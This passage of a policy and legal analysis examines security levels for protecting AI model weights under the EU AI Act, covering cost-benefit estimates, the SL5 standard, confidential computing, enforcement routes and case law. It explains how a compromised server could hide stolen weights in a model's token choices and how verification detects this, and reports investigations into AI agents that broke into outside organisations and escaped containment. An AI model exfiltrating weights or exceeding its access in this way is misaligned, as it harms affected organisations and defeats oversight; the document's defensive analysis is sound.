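A simple calculation shows how a model's lead and the harm it could do affect the case for SL4. All the numbers are invented, including the cost.

Suppose a model is nine months ahead of the best open model. States have a 20% chance per year of stealing it at SL3 and a 5% chance at SL4. Until an open model catches up, a thief causes €4 billion more harm per year than it could with open models. Protecting this model at SL4 costs €200 million more than at SL3, including the cost of any delay to its release.

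Over nine months, the chance of theft is 15% at SL3 and 3.75% at SL4, so SL4 lowers it by 11.25 percentage points. If the theft is equally likely at any time, the thief has the model to itself for four and a half months on average, long enough to cause €1.5 billion of harm. SL4 therefore avoids expected harm of 11.25% of €1.5 billion, or about €169 million, which is slightly less than SL4 costs.

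In general, the harm avoided is *d* × *H* × *L*² / 2, where *d* is the reduction in the yearly chance of theft, *H* is the harm per year and *L* is the lead in years. The lead is squared because a longer lead gives the thief more time both to steal the model and to use it. The table shows the harm avoided for other leads and harm estimates, for comparison with the cost of €200 million.

| Harm per year of use | 3-month lead | 9-month lead | 18-month lead |
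|---|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €2 million | €17 million | €68 million |
| €4 billion | €19 million | €169 million | €675 million |
| €40 billion | €188 million | €1.7 billion | €6.8 billion |

Doubling the harm doubles the benefit of SL4, while doubling the lead quadruples it. In the original case, a lead of ten months instead of nine would justify the cost. But people can estimate the lead to within perhaps a few months, whereas two reasonable experts could differ a hundredfold about the harm. Most disagreements about the answer therefore come from the harm estimate, even though the result is more sensitive to the lead.

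The kind of harm also matters, because the formula assumes that damage builds up steadily while the thief is ahead. If a state needed only a few days with the model to do €4 billion of damage, for example by finding a way into power grids, SL4 would avoid 11.25% of the full amount, or €450 million. The lead would then enter the calculation once instead of twice. If the stolen model helped a state build better models of its own, the harm could continue long after open models had caught up.

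The example also understates the case for SL4 by charging the whole cost to a single model. A company that stays ahead can use the same secure data centre for later models. If the €200 million protected two such models in turn, the expected benefit would be about €338 million.

Even with the original result, what the law requires depends on the test applied. Under a strict comparison, the company may stay at SL3 because the cost of €200 million exceeds the benefit of €169 million. Under the test that Teichmann borrows from safety engineering, it may stop there only if the cost grossly outweighs the benefit, and a difference of €31 million is hardly gross. With a three-month lead, the cost would be more than ten times the benefit, and the company could stop at SL3 under either test.

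A provider that wanted to avoid SL4 could choose a low figure for the harm. The AI Office could make this harder by asking how large the harm would have to be before SL4 was worth its cost. In the example, that threshold is about €4.7 billion a year. Specialists may never agree on how much damage a state would do with a stolen model, but they might agree on whether it would exceed that threshold.

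## Whether the highest levels can be built, and at what cost

The worked example used an invented figure of €200 million for the extra cost of SL4 over SL3. There appears to be no published estimate of what SL4 would cost a leading AI company. It is unclear whether a company with ordinary customers could reach SL5 at any price.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. It warned that some of the work might take years. Off-the-shelf products and normal industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined state.

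SL4 looked more achievable than SL5. RAND thought SL4's most important new technology, confidential computing, was feasible in the near term. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, treats SL5 as the first level that companies cannot reach without coordinating with each other and with government.

### What has changed since 2024

Several people have since put dates on SL5. There seems to be no comparable public timetable for SL4.

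| Source | Date | What would be ready | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiergart | May 2025 | The option of SL5 for American AI companies | Within three years |
| Nevo | 2025 | The tools for SL5, through a US government programme | After two to three years |
| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | March 2026 | The option of SL5 for leading AI companies | 2028 or 2029 |
| RAND | August 2026 | SL5 data centres that only run finished models | Construction could start now |

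The first three dates are goals set by people who want others to fund and join the work. The dates also aren't independent, since Thiergart helped write the standard and Nevo led the RAND report it builds on.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for inference, or running trained models. Its design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the most critical components behave as intended.

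Such a facility would have little connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so the claim that SL5 is possible for inference is so far based on a design, not a working facility.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, describe the compromises behind a data centre that can withstand an attack by a state. They accept delays and intermittent service, omit networking, restrict what people can physically bring in, and keep almost everyone off the site. They prefer to decide what the building is for and remove every feature it doesn't need, arguing that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre achieves little.

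This is a sensible way to protect a model that answers a few important questions a day, but it is hard to see how a company could run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people under the same protections.

### The SL5 standard of March 2026

The SL5 Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed public account of what an AI company would have to do. The task force worked with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from leading AI companies and government specialists. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), with the caveat that the people thanked do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

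The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. Each entry repeats the text of a NIST control, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves to the organisation, and adds guidance for SL5. For example, one NIST control restricts unescorted access to a facility but lets the organisation decide who qualifies. The overlay requires the highest of the staff clearances it defines. A company that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would add.

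Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's families. The largest groups are communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply chains, with nine. Ten of the 43 mostly refer the reader to NIST's existing guidance on supply chains, so the draft covers that subject in less detail than readers might expect from the number of controls.

These controls were chosen because they take years to prepare. A company can change a password policy in a week, but it can't quickly add shielding to a finished building or a security feature to a finished chip. Doing the slow work now is meant to make the six-month switch to SL5 possible later.

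The draft leaves most of the other controls needed for SL5 to later versions, which will build on the US Defense Department's requirements for secret information in the cloud. It also has no measures specifically against a model copying its own weights out of the system, and it gives no figure for how fast data may leave the most sensitive systems. Its rules on vetting staff depend on a separate document.

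### What the controls would do to daily work

The standard puts everything that touches a protected model on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas with stricter rules. The network supports training, research and internal use, but the public can't reach anything on it, so a company couldn't use it to sell access to the model through an ordinary online service. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

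Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run in a Weight Enclave. The standard also bans interactive coding there, so researchers could not run a few lines of code, look at the result and change the next line, as they often do. Someone studying a model's inner workings would have to prepare the whole experiment outside the enclave and wait for approval. Elsewhere on the network, AI models can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments, but those experiments have no direct access to the weights.

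**Training in several places.** Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as drives that staff carry between sites. Training one model across several data centres requires exchanging large amounts of data throughout, so these limits could make it impossible. The paper suggests, as a speculative alternative, that sites could exchange their updates once a day by physical delivery, and it invites better ideas.

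Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times in areas that hold protected information. Anyone else, including a supplier's technician, needs a continuous escort. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, camera or microphone, so staff cannot make video calls there. The highest clearance also restricts what staff may do after they leave the company, which could make some of the best engineers reluctant to apply for it.

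All outside data must stay in a separate area until the company has screened it for hidden attacks, such as text designed to plant a backdoor in a model during training. Automated tools do most of the screening, and people review what the tools flag. According to the standard itself, current methods cannot reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. A company could therefore follow this control fully and still let in poisoned data.

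Some of the open questions are legal rather than technical. Besides the doubts about private vetting, the standard does not settle how to vet foreign staff to the same level, or whether laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it calls for. EU privacy and employment law would probably raise similar difficulties. The standard also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but leaves open whether such a certificate would mean much.

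### Technical routes that could lower the cost

Much of the disruption comes from keeping people and networks away from the weights. Better hardware could make some of this isolation unnecessary by preventing anyone from copying the model, so a company could let more people use it.

#### Chips that protect what they are processing

Confidential computing lets a company send encrypted weights to a chip that decrypts them only internally. Before sending them, the company can request attestation from the chip, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. Anthropic published a paper, developed with the security company Irregular, that sets out principles for using this approach to run a model while hiding its weights, its users' data or both.

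Current chips fall short of SL5. According to the SL5 standard, memory protection and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor in the host machine, so an attacker who controls that processor might bypass them. Commercial chipmakers also generally don't promise that their chips will resist an attacker who opens the hardware. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin systems have encryption spanning a whole rack. This should help protect data moving between chips, but the chips must still decrypt the data to do calculations.

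Another gap is that an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, into a program that leaks the weights. Chips could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, and researchers have demonstrated this in a prototype design. Manufacturers need years to add such features, and customers have to ask for them before the chip's design is final.

#### A sealed box for the weights

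Banks already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. RAND proposed a similar device for AI, which would accept a question and return an answer but have no function for exporting the model.

The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security, but neither was among the six they considered most cost-effective. Both may well make SL4 or SL5 cheaper to reach once they exist, but they are expensive to develop.

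#### Limits on data leaving the servers

A limit on outgoing data works best when the weights are much larger than all the data that legitimately has to leave. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the size of weights makes them unusually easy to defend, since nobody can memorise a terabyte or read it out over the phone. The SL5 standard suggests ways to keep legitimate traffic small, such as removing the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.

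A limit on outgoing data protects the weights less well when the model serves many customers. Each answer is tiny, but a company with enough customers may send out as much data in a day as the weights contain. A limit high enough to serve those customers would also let a thief who can hide the weights in the answers extract them.

#### Checking answers for stolen weights

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study this kind of theft. They assume the attacker controls the servers that run the model and either poses as a customer or has an accomplice who does.

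A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to pick one. An attacker can replace the random choice with one that encodes part of the weights. If "big" and "large" are about equally likely, for example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. The answer would read normally, but an accomplice could extract that part of the weights from it.

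The proposed defence fixes the random numbers in advance, so that on an uncompromised server each next token is almost fully determined. A separate, well-protected server then runs the model over the finished answer and checks whether each token is the one the model should have produced. A model can process existing text three to ten times faster than it can generate new text, so checking every answer would take roughly 10% to 33% more computing, and checking only a sample would take less.

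Honest servers sometimes choose different tokens even with the same random numbers, because tiny rounding differences between machines can change the result when the choice is close. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each token was, allowing for these differences, and flagged tokens that rounding was unlikely to explain. An attacker can still hide information in the close choices, but risks detection by hiding it anywhere else.

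Researchers tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker avoiding detection was limited to less than 0.5% of the traffic for carrying stolen data. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, this leaves under 5 gigabytes a day, so stealing the whole model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

That is a large improvement, but whether 200 days is enough depends on the model's lead. With the worked example's nine-month lead, a patient thief would finish with more than two months of that lead left to use the model. A company could gain more time by also cutting its outgoing traffic, and it would have many more chances to notice the intruder.

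The tested models are probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the method covers only theft through a model's answers, not theft by, for example, a bribed engineer who copies the weights to a drive. The paper also gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. A company that runs a million checks a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second, and only the lower number seems manageable for a team of people.

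Rinberg and colleagues see their method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4. It is attractive because it barely changes how researchers work, unlike most SL4 measures, and because it also catches ordinary bugs.

### What it would cost

The public estimates are few and mostly not numbers.

| Cost | Who estimated it | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building full-scale SL5 facilities in the US | Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars | No breakdown |
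| Reaching some of its former security and safety commitments alone | Anthropic, as GovAI reports | Prohibitive | The company's own judgement |
| Dividing up knowledge as US secret programmes do | Thiergart | "Prohibitive productivity costs" | Conversations with AI companies |
| Productivity lost to SL4 and SL5 measures | RAND's experts | They disagreed widely | Interviews |
| Delay in switching to SL5 | SL5 Task Force | Six months, after years of preparation | A target |
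| Checking answers for stolen weights | Rinberg and colleagues | Minimal | Tests on small open models |
| Moving one company from SL3 to SL4 | Nobody | None | None |
| Extra staff for vetting, guarding and escorting | Nobody | None | None |

Nevo's figure is the only amount of money in the table, and it isn't clear how much of it would pay for security. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that an ordinary AI data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year. Over three years, such a site would cost more than $25 billion, even without protection against states. Much of Nevo's figure may therefore be the normal cost of a large data centre.

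Even the full amount is modest compared with what the industry already spends. New America, an American think tank, lists early-2025 pledges of $500 billion for the Stargate data centre project and $60–65 billion from Meta. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, some analysts expect the largest cloud companies to invest more than a trillion dollars by 2027. If SL5 facilities cost $30 billion, that would be 6% of the Stargate pledge.

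Training a single model can cost far less than such a building. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models are old, and leading companies now spend far more, but a smaller provider might still train a systemic-risk model for an amount in this range. That provider couldn't pay for a building that costs a hundred times as much as its model, but it might be able to rent space in one if a cloud company built it.

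The invented €200 million for SL4 would be 2% to 3% of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. That seems plausible for equipment and guards, but it could be far too low if SL4 slows research. If a company's best researchers became 10% less productive, the loss could easily exceed the cost of the hardware. The experts' disagreement about productivity therefore matters more than the missing construction figures. Nobody seems to have measured SL4's effect on productivity, for example by having one research team work under SL4 rules for a few months.

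Interruptions are also expensive. At Epoch AI's rate, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $23 million a day, so a security team that wanted to shut one down for a week to investigate would have to justify a cost of more than $160 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intruder. It also warns that monitoring tools designed for offices may not cope with the amount of data that AI systems move.

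Timing probably affects the cost more than anything else a company controls. IAPS finds that designing security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, which is sometimes impossible. Companies are building many of their largest sites now, and a company that leaves out shielding and secure chips today may have to choose in 2029 between expensive reconstruction and not reaching SL5.

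### The proposal for a US national effort

Nevo does not expect companies to pay for SL5 themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and could fall behind competitors that spend less. Nevo therefore proposed in 2025 that the White House lead a "sprint" across the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and the main research funders.

The work would cover hardware, software, staff, buildings and continuing support. Government researchers would develop tools to find and rewrite insecure code, because a leading company's software can run to billions of lines. Agencies would share protective technology they have so far kept to themselves, and help screen staff with access to sensitive systems. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems as a foreign state might, using methods that commercial testers cannot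 use.

First, a feasibility study would look at which existing sites could be converted. Small pilot facilities would then run trained models, to test the technology and to provide emergency protection for a model found after training to be more dangerous than expected. The government would build full-scale SL5 data centres only after that, and would own and run them together with companies. RAND's 2026 design for inference fits the pilot stage well.

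Private companies could get better equipment through such a programme. The SL5 standard mentions NSA-approved encryption devices that only the government and its contractors can obtain, and a trusted chip-making scheme that is closed to companies without government contracts.

NIST has drafted a guideline, SP 800-239, on securing AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, the draft divides responsibility between the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with most emphasis on the operator. That division also matters in Europe, because Article 55 places the whole duty on the provider, even if a cloud company owns the data centre.

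If SL5 depends on help from American agencies, that help might be available to an American company but not to a French one. The EU's AI Office can't order the NSA to provide it. European governments could offer similar help, but a provider can hardly be at fault for lacking help that no government has offered.

### What EU law can require if a level is out of reach

The Court of Justice recognises that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, but it does not accept the excuse easily. In 2018, it annulled the part of a Commission decision that had found it impossible for Italy to recover unlawful tax relief (C-622/16 P). The Commission had reasoned that Italy's tax databases lacked the necessary information, but it had not checked whether there was another way to work out the amounts.

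After RAND's 2026 report, a provider that called SL5 impossible could not just say that SL5 does not exist. It would have to explain why it could not run this particular model in a facility of the kind RAND describes. Often it could, but it would lose most of its customers by doing so. It would then be arguing that SL5 is disproportionate, and the strength of that argument depends on how dangerous the model is.

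#### Best effort

The AI Office could require the highest level achievable now and serious work towards the next one. This fits the view that adequate protection depends on the state of the art and doesn't include what nobody can do. But Article 55 requires providers to "ensure" an adequate level, and a company that tries hard but remains exposed has not ensured it. A company's effort is therefore easier to defend as a basis for deciding whether and how heavily to fine it than as a definition of adequate protection.

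It also needs checkpoints, or a company could work towards SL4 indefinitely without reaching it. The SL5 standard can help because it identifies the decisions that can't wait. The AI Office could ask whether a provider has told its chip supplier which security features it needs, whether its next data centre will have room for isolated enclaves, and whether it has started vetting the staff who would work there. A provider that answered no to all three would struggle to claim it was making an effort.

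#### A deadline

A deadline would help providers and their suppliers plan. The AI Act already sets one for older models, which must comply by August 2027. Article 55 has no timetable for higher security, but Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. If the provider offers commitments in response, the Commission can make them binding. A commitment to reach SL4 by a certain date could therefore become enforceable without a new law.

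A deadline for SL4 seems realistic because most of the technology exists or is close to ready. One for SL5 would be riskier, because the provider depends on chipmakers and governments that the deadline would not bind. If they were late, the Commission would have to postpone the deadline or punish the provider for someone else's delay.

A deadline also does not protect the model in the meantime. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, so the model that most needs SL5 could exist a year before that protection is available.

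#### Not developing or offering the model

Under the Code, a provider may not proceed if the systemic risks are unacceptable, so providers of some models may have to wait until the necessary protection exists. Waiting is the only option that fully protects people from the theft of a model that nobody can yet secure, but it is also the option companies are least likely to choose voluntarily.

Anthropic's old pause commitment gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, GovAI explains, because admitting it could lead to very costly measures or a pause. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to change its policy. One critic replied in the LessWrong discussion that a promise the company can change at any time is not a commitment.

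That criticism would not apply to a legal duty, because a provider cannot rewrite Article 55. Providers would still have an incentive to underestimate their models, and a large fine might strengthen it. The AI Office would therefore have to run its own tests or rely on independent ones, at least for models close to a threshold.

The Commission has more control over sales than over training, since it has no clear power to stop a company from training a model elsewhere and using it internally. A ban on release need not be total, because a provider could offer a weaker version to the public and run the full model only in a secure inference facility, for hospitals, governments or others who can accept slow answers and few features. The provider would lose most of the revenue from its best model until it could protect the weights on a normal service, which would give it a good commercial reason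 to develop that protection.

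## Who should choose the required level

Keeping a model off the market until it is adequately protected only works if someone has decided what level of protection is adequate. At present, the provider decides first, in its Security Goal, and the AI Office can disagree later. The decision could instead go to the European standards bodies, to security agencies, or to the European Parliament and Council, which adopted the AI Act.

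| Chooser | Legal power today | Knowledge | Incentives | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Sets its own goal under the Code | Its models, systems and staff, but little about foreign intelligence services | To spend less and release sooner, though it also wants to keep its weights | To the AI Office, the courts and its shareholders |
| AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models, request measures and fine | What providers report and what its own tests show, across all providers | To avoid blame for a theft, but also for models that companies withhold from Europe | To the European Parliament and the Court of Justice |
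| Standards bodies | Draft a standard if the Commission asks for one | Whatever the participating companies and specialists know | To find a text that the participants can all accept | To the Commission, which can refuse to recognise the standard |
| Security agencies | None over Article 55, but they can advise | The most about state attackers | To keep their sources and methods secret | Mostly to national governments and parliaments, often in private |
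| Parliament and Council | Can write any level into the Act | Mostly what others tell them | To satisfy voters and national governments | To voters and the Court of Justice |

The knowledge needed to choose the level is badly divided between providers and intelligence agencies, which have little reason to share it with each other. Agencies also have a conflict of interest, since many exploit software flaws themselves and some might want to obtain another country's best model.

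The Code includes internal checks meant to limit the provider's optimism. According to a report the European Commission published in October 2026, Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four separate responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The manager who sets the Security Goal therefore shouldn't be the only person who checks it, although the company pays all of these people.

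Parliament and Council have the best democratic claim to decide, but they are slow. Even the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which was quick for an EU law, took effect eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The original Act took more than three years. A law that named a class of attacker would stay current longer than one that listed security measures, but the legislators would still need someone else to update the description of that attacker.

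### How the AI Office could reject a Security Goal

Suppose a provider follows the Code and plans for criminals and insiders, but says it doesn't expect an attack by a state. The Act does not require the AI Office to approve Security Goals, so the Office has no formal way to reject this provider's goal. It would have to show that the provider's protection is inadequate under Article 55.

The AI Office would probably begin by requesting information from the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and the deadline. The AI Office could ask whether the provider has received government warnings, how it decided that no state would attack, and how its defences performed in simulated attacks. Cornelißen notes that a false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

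If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to anything the provider's employees can reach. It can also appoint outside experts after checking their independence and information security.

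These powers are better suited to testing a model than a company. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention office inspections or staff interviews, which the Commission can use in competition cases. An evaluator with access to the servers could find a forgotten copy of the weights, but would have trouble finding out how easily someone could bribe an engineer. The Commission could perhaps argue that access to the infrastructure includes the right to simulate an attack on it.

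An evaluation also gives thieves a new way in. The Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Someone who had stolen an evaluator's credentials could then explore the provider's systems without being recorded. The AI Office would be wise to run its own logging whenever it uses this power, and to hold its evaluators to the same security standards it expects of the provider.

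The Commission can next request action under Article 93. As adopted in 2024, the article lets the Commission request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but that provision does not mention Article 55. For weak security, the Commission would therefore probably use its separate power to request a reduction in risk. It can do so only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk in the Union. The Commission can also restrict sales of the model or order its withdrawal. The Commission and the provider would probably negotiate first, and the provider might offer to add state attackers to its security goal.

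If the Commission and the provider can't agree on the required level, the Commission can begin proceedings for a fine. It has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases, if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine, so its judges would ultimately decide whether a provider should have planned for an attack by a state.

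The AI Office would have a much easier case against a signatory that left out criminal syndicates than against one that left out states. The Code's glossary covers criminal syndicates, and the signatory has agreed to follow the Code. A case about states would depend on the meaning of the word "expected".

### The first requests for information

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August 2026 that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests that week, which fits the date of 24 August given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. The date of 29 August given on some websites must therefore be too late.

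Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission used these requests to ask whether developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models. One aim was to prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models.

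Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Some developers of the "most advanced" models had received a request, but others had not, because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions on Article 55.

OpenAI and Anthropic became the first known targets of an investigation in the autumn. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating them because an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and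 sent formal requests.

The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November. According to its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and whether any of these cases had affected the EU. It also asked what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

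The autumn requests therefore covered security, but mainly measures to contain a model. A company could give excellent answers about its test environments and still have weak defences against theft. The August requests are more relevant to security levels because they covered theft. The Commission hasn't published the questions, so it is unknown whether the AI Office asked any provider to name the attackers it defends against or to compare its security with RAND's levels. The Commission has not announced a fine or any decision on whether a provider's security is adequate.

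The investigation could still matter for theft because it may show how far the Act applies to a company's research. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption leaves the AI Office with no power over testing. That reading would also widen the gap in the Act's protection against theft before a model's release.

### Whether the AI Office has enough expertise

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The figures may differ because they are from different dates or use different definitions of the unit.

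Either staffing figure is small for the work required. The Code's chairs expected 5 to 15 providers, so 40 people would mean about three to eight per provider if they only checked security. An OC3 syndicate, by comparison, has ten people working on a single target. The staff also have to handle biological risks, manipulation, loss of control and incident reports.

Outside help makes up for some of this. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Such tests show what a thief would gain from a model. To choose a level, the AI Office also needs to know how well the provider would resist the thief, which ENISA can't learn from the model.

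The AI Act also has a Scientific Panel of independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. The panel can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and the Commission can then request information, evaluate the model and ask for measures. Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the Commission. They are well placed to judge a model's capabilities, but probably less well placed to judge those of a foreign intelligence service.

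In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) mentions Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside leading AI companies. Lena thinks access alone won't be enough, because the AI Office enforces criteria that the providers partly write. The article proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgements every provider has to make. Providers would still decide as they liked, but would have to place each decision on the list and explain it.

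Martino Lena does not apply the idea to weight security, but it would work well there. Providers would state which of RAND's five attacker classes, or an equivalent, they had planned for and why. The AI Office could then see that four companies plan for OC4 and the fifth only for OC3, even before anyone had agreed on the right level.

### Routes for writing a level into law

A named level could enter EU law, or come close to it, in several ways.

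| Route | Who decides | Effect on providers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Commission | Shows what the AI Office will normally accept | Guidance on other parts of the Code, but no named level |
| Revised Code | Outside experts draft it and the Commission assesses it | Applies to signatories | The July 2025 text still applies |
| Common rules under Article 56 | Commission, by implementing act | Bind every provider | Not available while the Code counts as adequate |
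| Harmonised standard | A European standards body, at the Commission's request | Gives a presumption of conformity | No standard exists for Article 55 |
| Common specifications under Article 41 | Commission, by implementing act | Give the same presumption | None exist for Article 55 |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and Council | Binds every provider | The 2026 amendment did not change Article 55 |

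No draft that would bring a security level in by any of these routes appears to be public.

Guidance would be the quickest option. The AI Office has already begun to clarify vague parts of the Code this way. The October report on Commitment 8 includes a detailed checklist for providers, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator independent and qualified. The AI Office could clarify the phrase "other expected threat actors" in the same way, perhaps by listing the facts that make a state attack expected.

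The AI Office and the Code's signatories also discuss such questions in a taskforce. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered specific safety and security measures, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These meetings can settle practical problems quickly, but they are a poor place to choose a security level because the companies taking part would have to pay for a high level, and much of the harm from a low one could fall on people outside the taskforce.

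A revised Code could restore the SL3 minimum from the earlier drafts. The minimum would again apply only to signatories, and a company that disliked the change could leave.

Article 56, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission use an implementing act to set common, binding rules on the duties of all model providers, but only if no code was ready by August 2025 or the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Code was ready, and the Commission has assessed it as adequate. To use this power, the Commission would have to reverse that assessment, and it would need a good reason, such as a run of thefts from companies that had followed the Code.

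Article 41 has a similar obstacle. The Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has asked for a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an unsatisfactory standard. A provider that doesn't follow the specifications must show that its own solution is at least as good. The specifications would therefore be close to a rebuttable minimum, which fits the wording of Article 55 better than a fixed minimum.

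A harmonised standard would have the most technical support, but it would probably take years. The European standards for high-risk AI systems were so late that the delay became one of the reasons for postponing the rules. Large companies can also afford to send more experts to the drafting meetings than universities or civil society groups can.

### Whether a private American report can define an EU duty

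EU law relies heavily on private standards, and the Court of Justice has accepted this under certain conditions. In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that had swelled under a Dublin youth centre and cracked its floors, and the case depended on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, because the Commission requests the standard, supervises the work and publishes a reference to it.

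No EU institution commissioned or supervised RAND's report. Many of the people RAND interviewed worked at leading AI companies, so the firms that the security levels would bind had a large part in shaping them. The report is no less useful as evidence for that, and the Code can cite it as an example, but an EU institution would have to adopt the levels before they could bind anyone.

A harmonised standard for AI security would also have to be open to anyone who asked for it, including attackers. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, which people normally had to buy. The Court ruled in 2024 that the public interest in reading the law outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. Publishing a requirement to protect against criminal syndicates is no problem, but attackers' access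 is a good reason to leave details such as alarm settings out of the standard.

A 2022 case about cigarettes (C-160/20) deals more directly with references to outside documents. An EU directive limits the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke and refers to standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for measuring them. The EU never published those standards in its Official Journal. The Court held that they could not bind the general public but could bind tobacco companies with access to the official text. AI companies can download RAND's report for free, so an EU law that referred to it could probably bind them on the same reasoning.

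The legislators would still have to avoid giving RAND the power to change the duty. In *Meroni* (9/56, 1958), the Court refused to let a European authority delegate broad discretion to private bodies that ran a scheme for scrap metal. If a law required "SL3 as defined by RAND", RAND could raise or lower the EU's requirement by publishing a new edition. Citing the 2024 edition would avoid this, but the standard would go out of date.

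Copying the idea without the name would be simpler. The Code's glossary already does this for non-state attackers. The EU could define all the attacker classes it needs in its own text, in every official language, and revise them itself. The levels would keep their technical content, and the objection that an American organisation is writing EU law would be much weaker.

### How nuclear law divides the task

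Nuclear operators have long faced a similar problem, because terrorists or states might attack a power station and the harm would fall mostly on others. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that each state assess the threat and tell operators what they must withstand. Many states do this with a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat.

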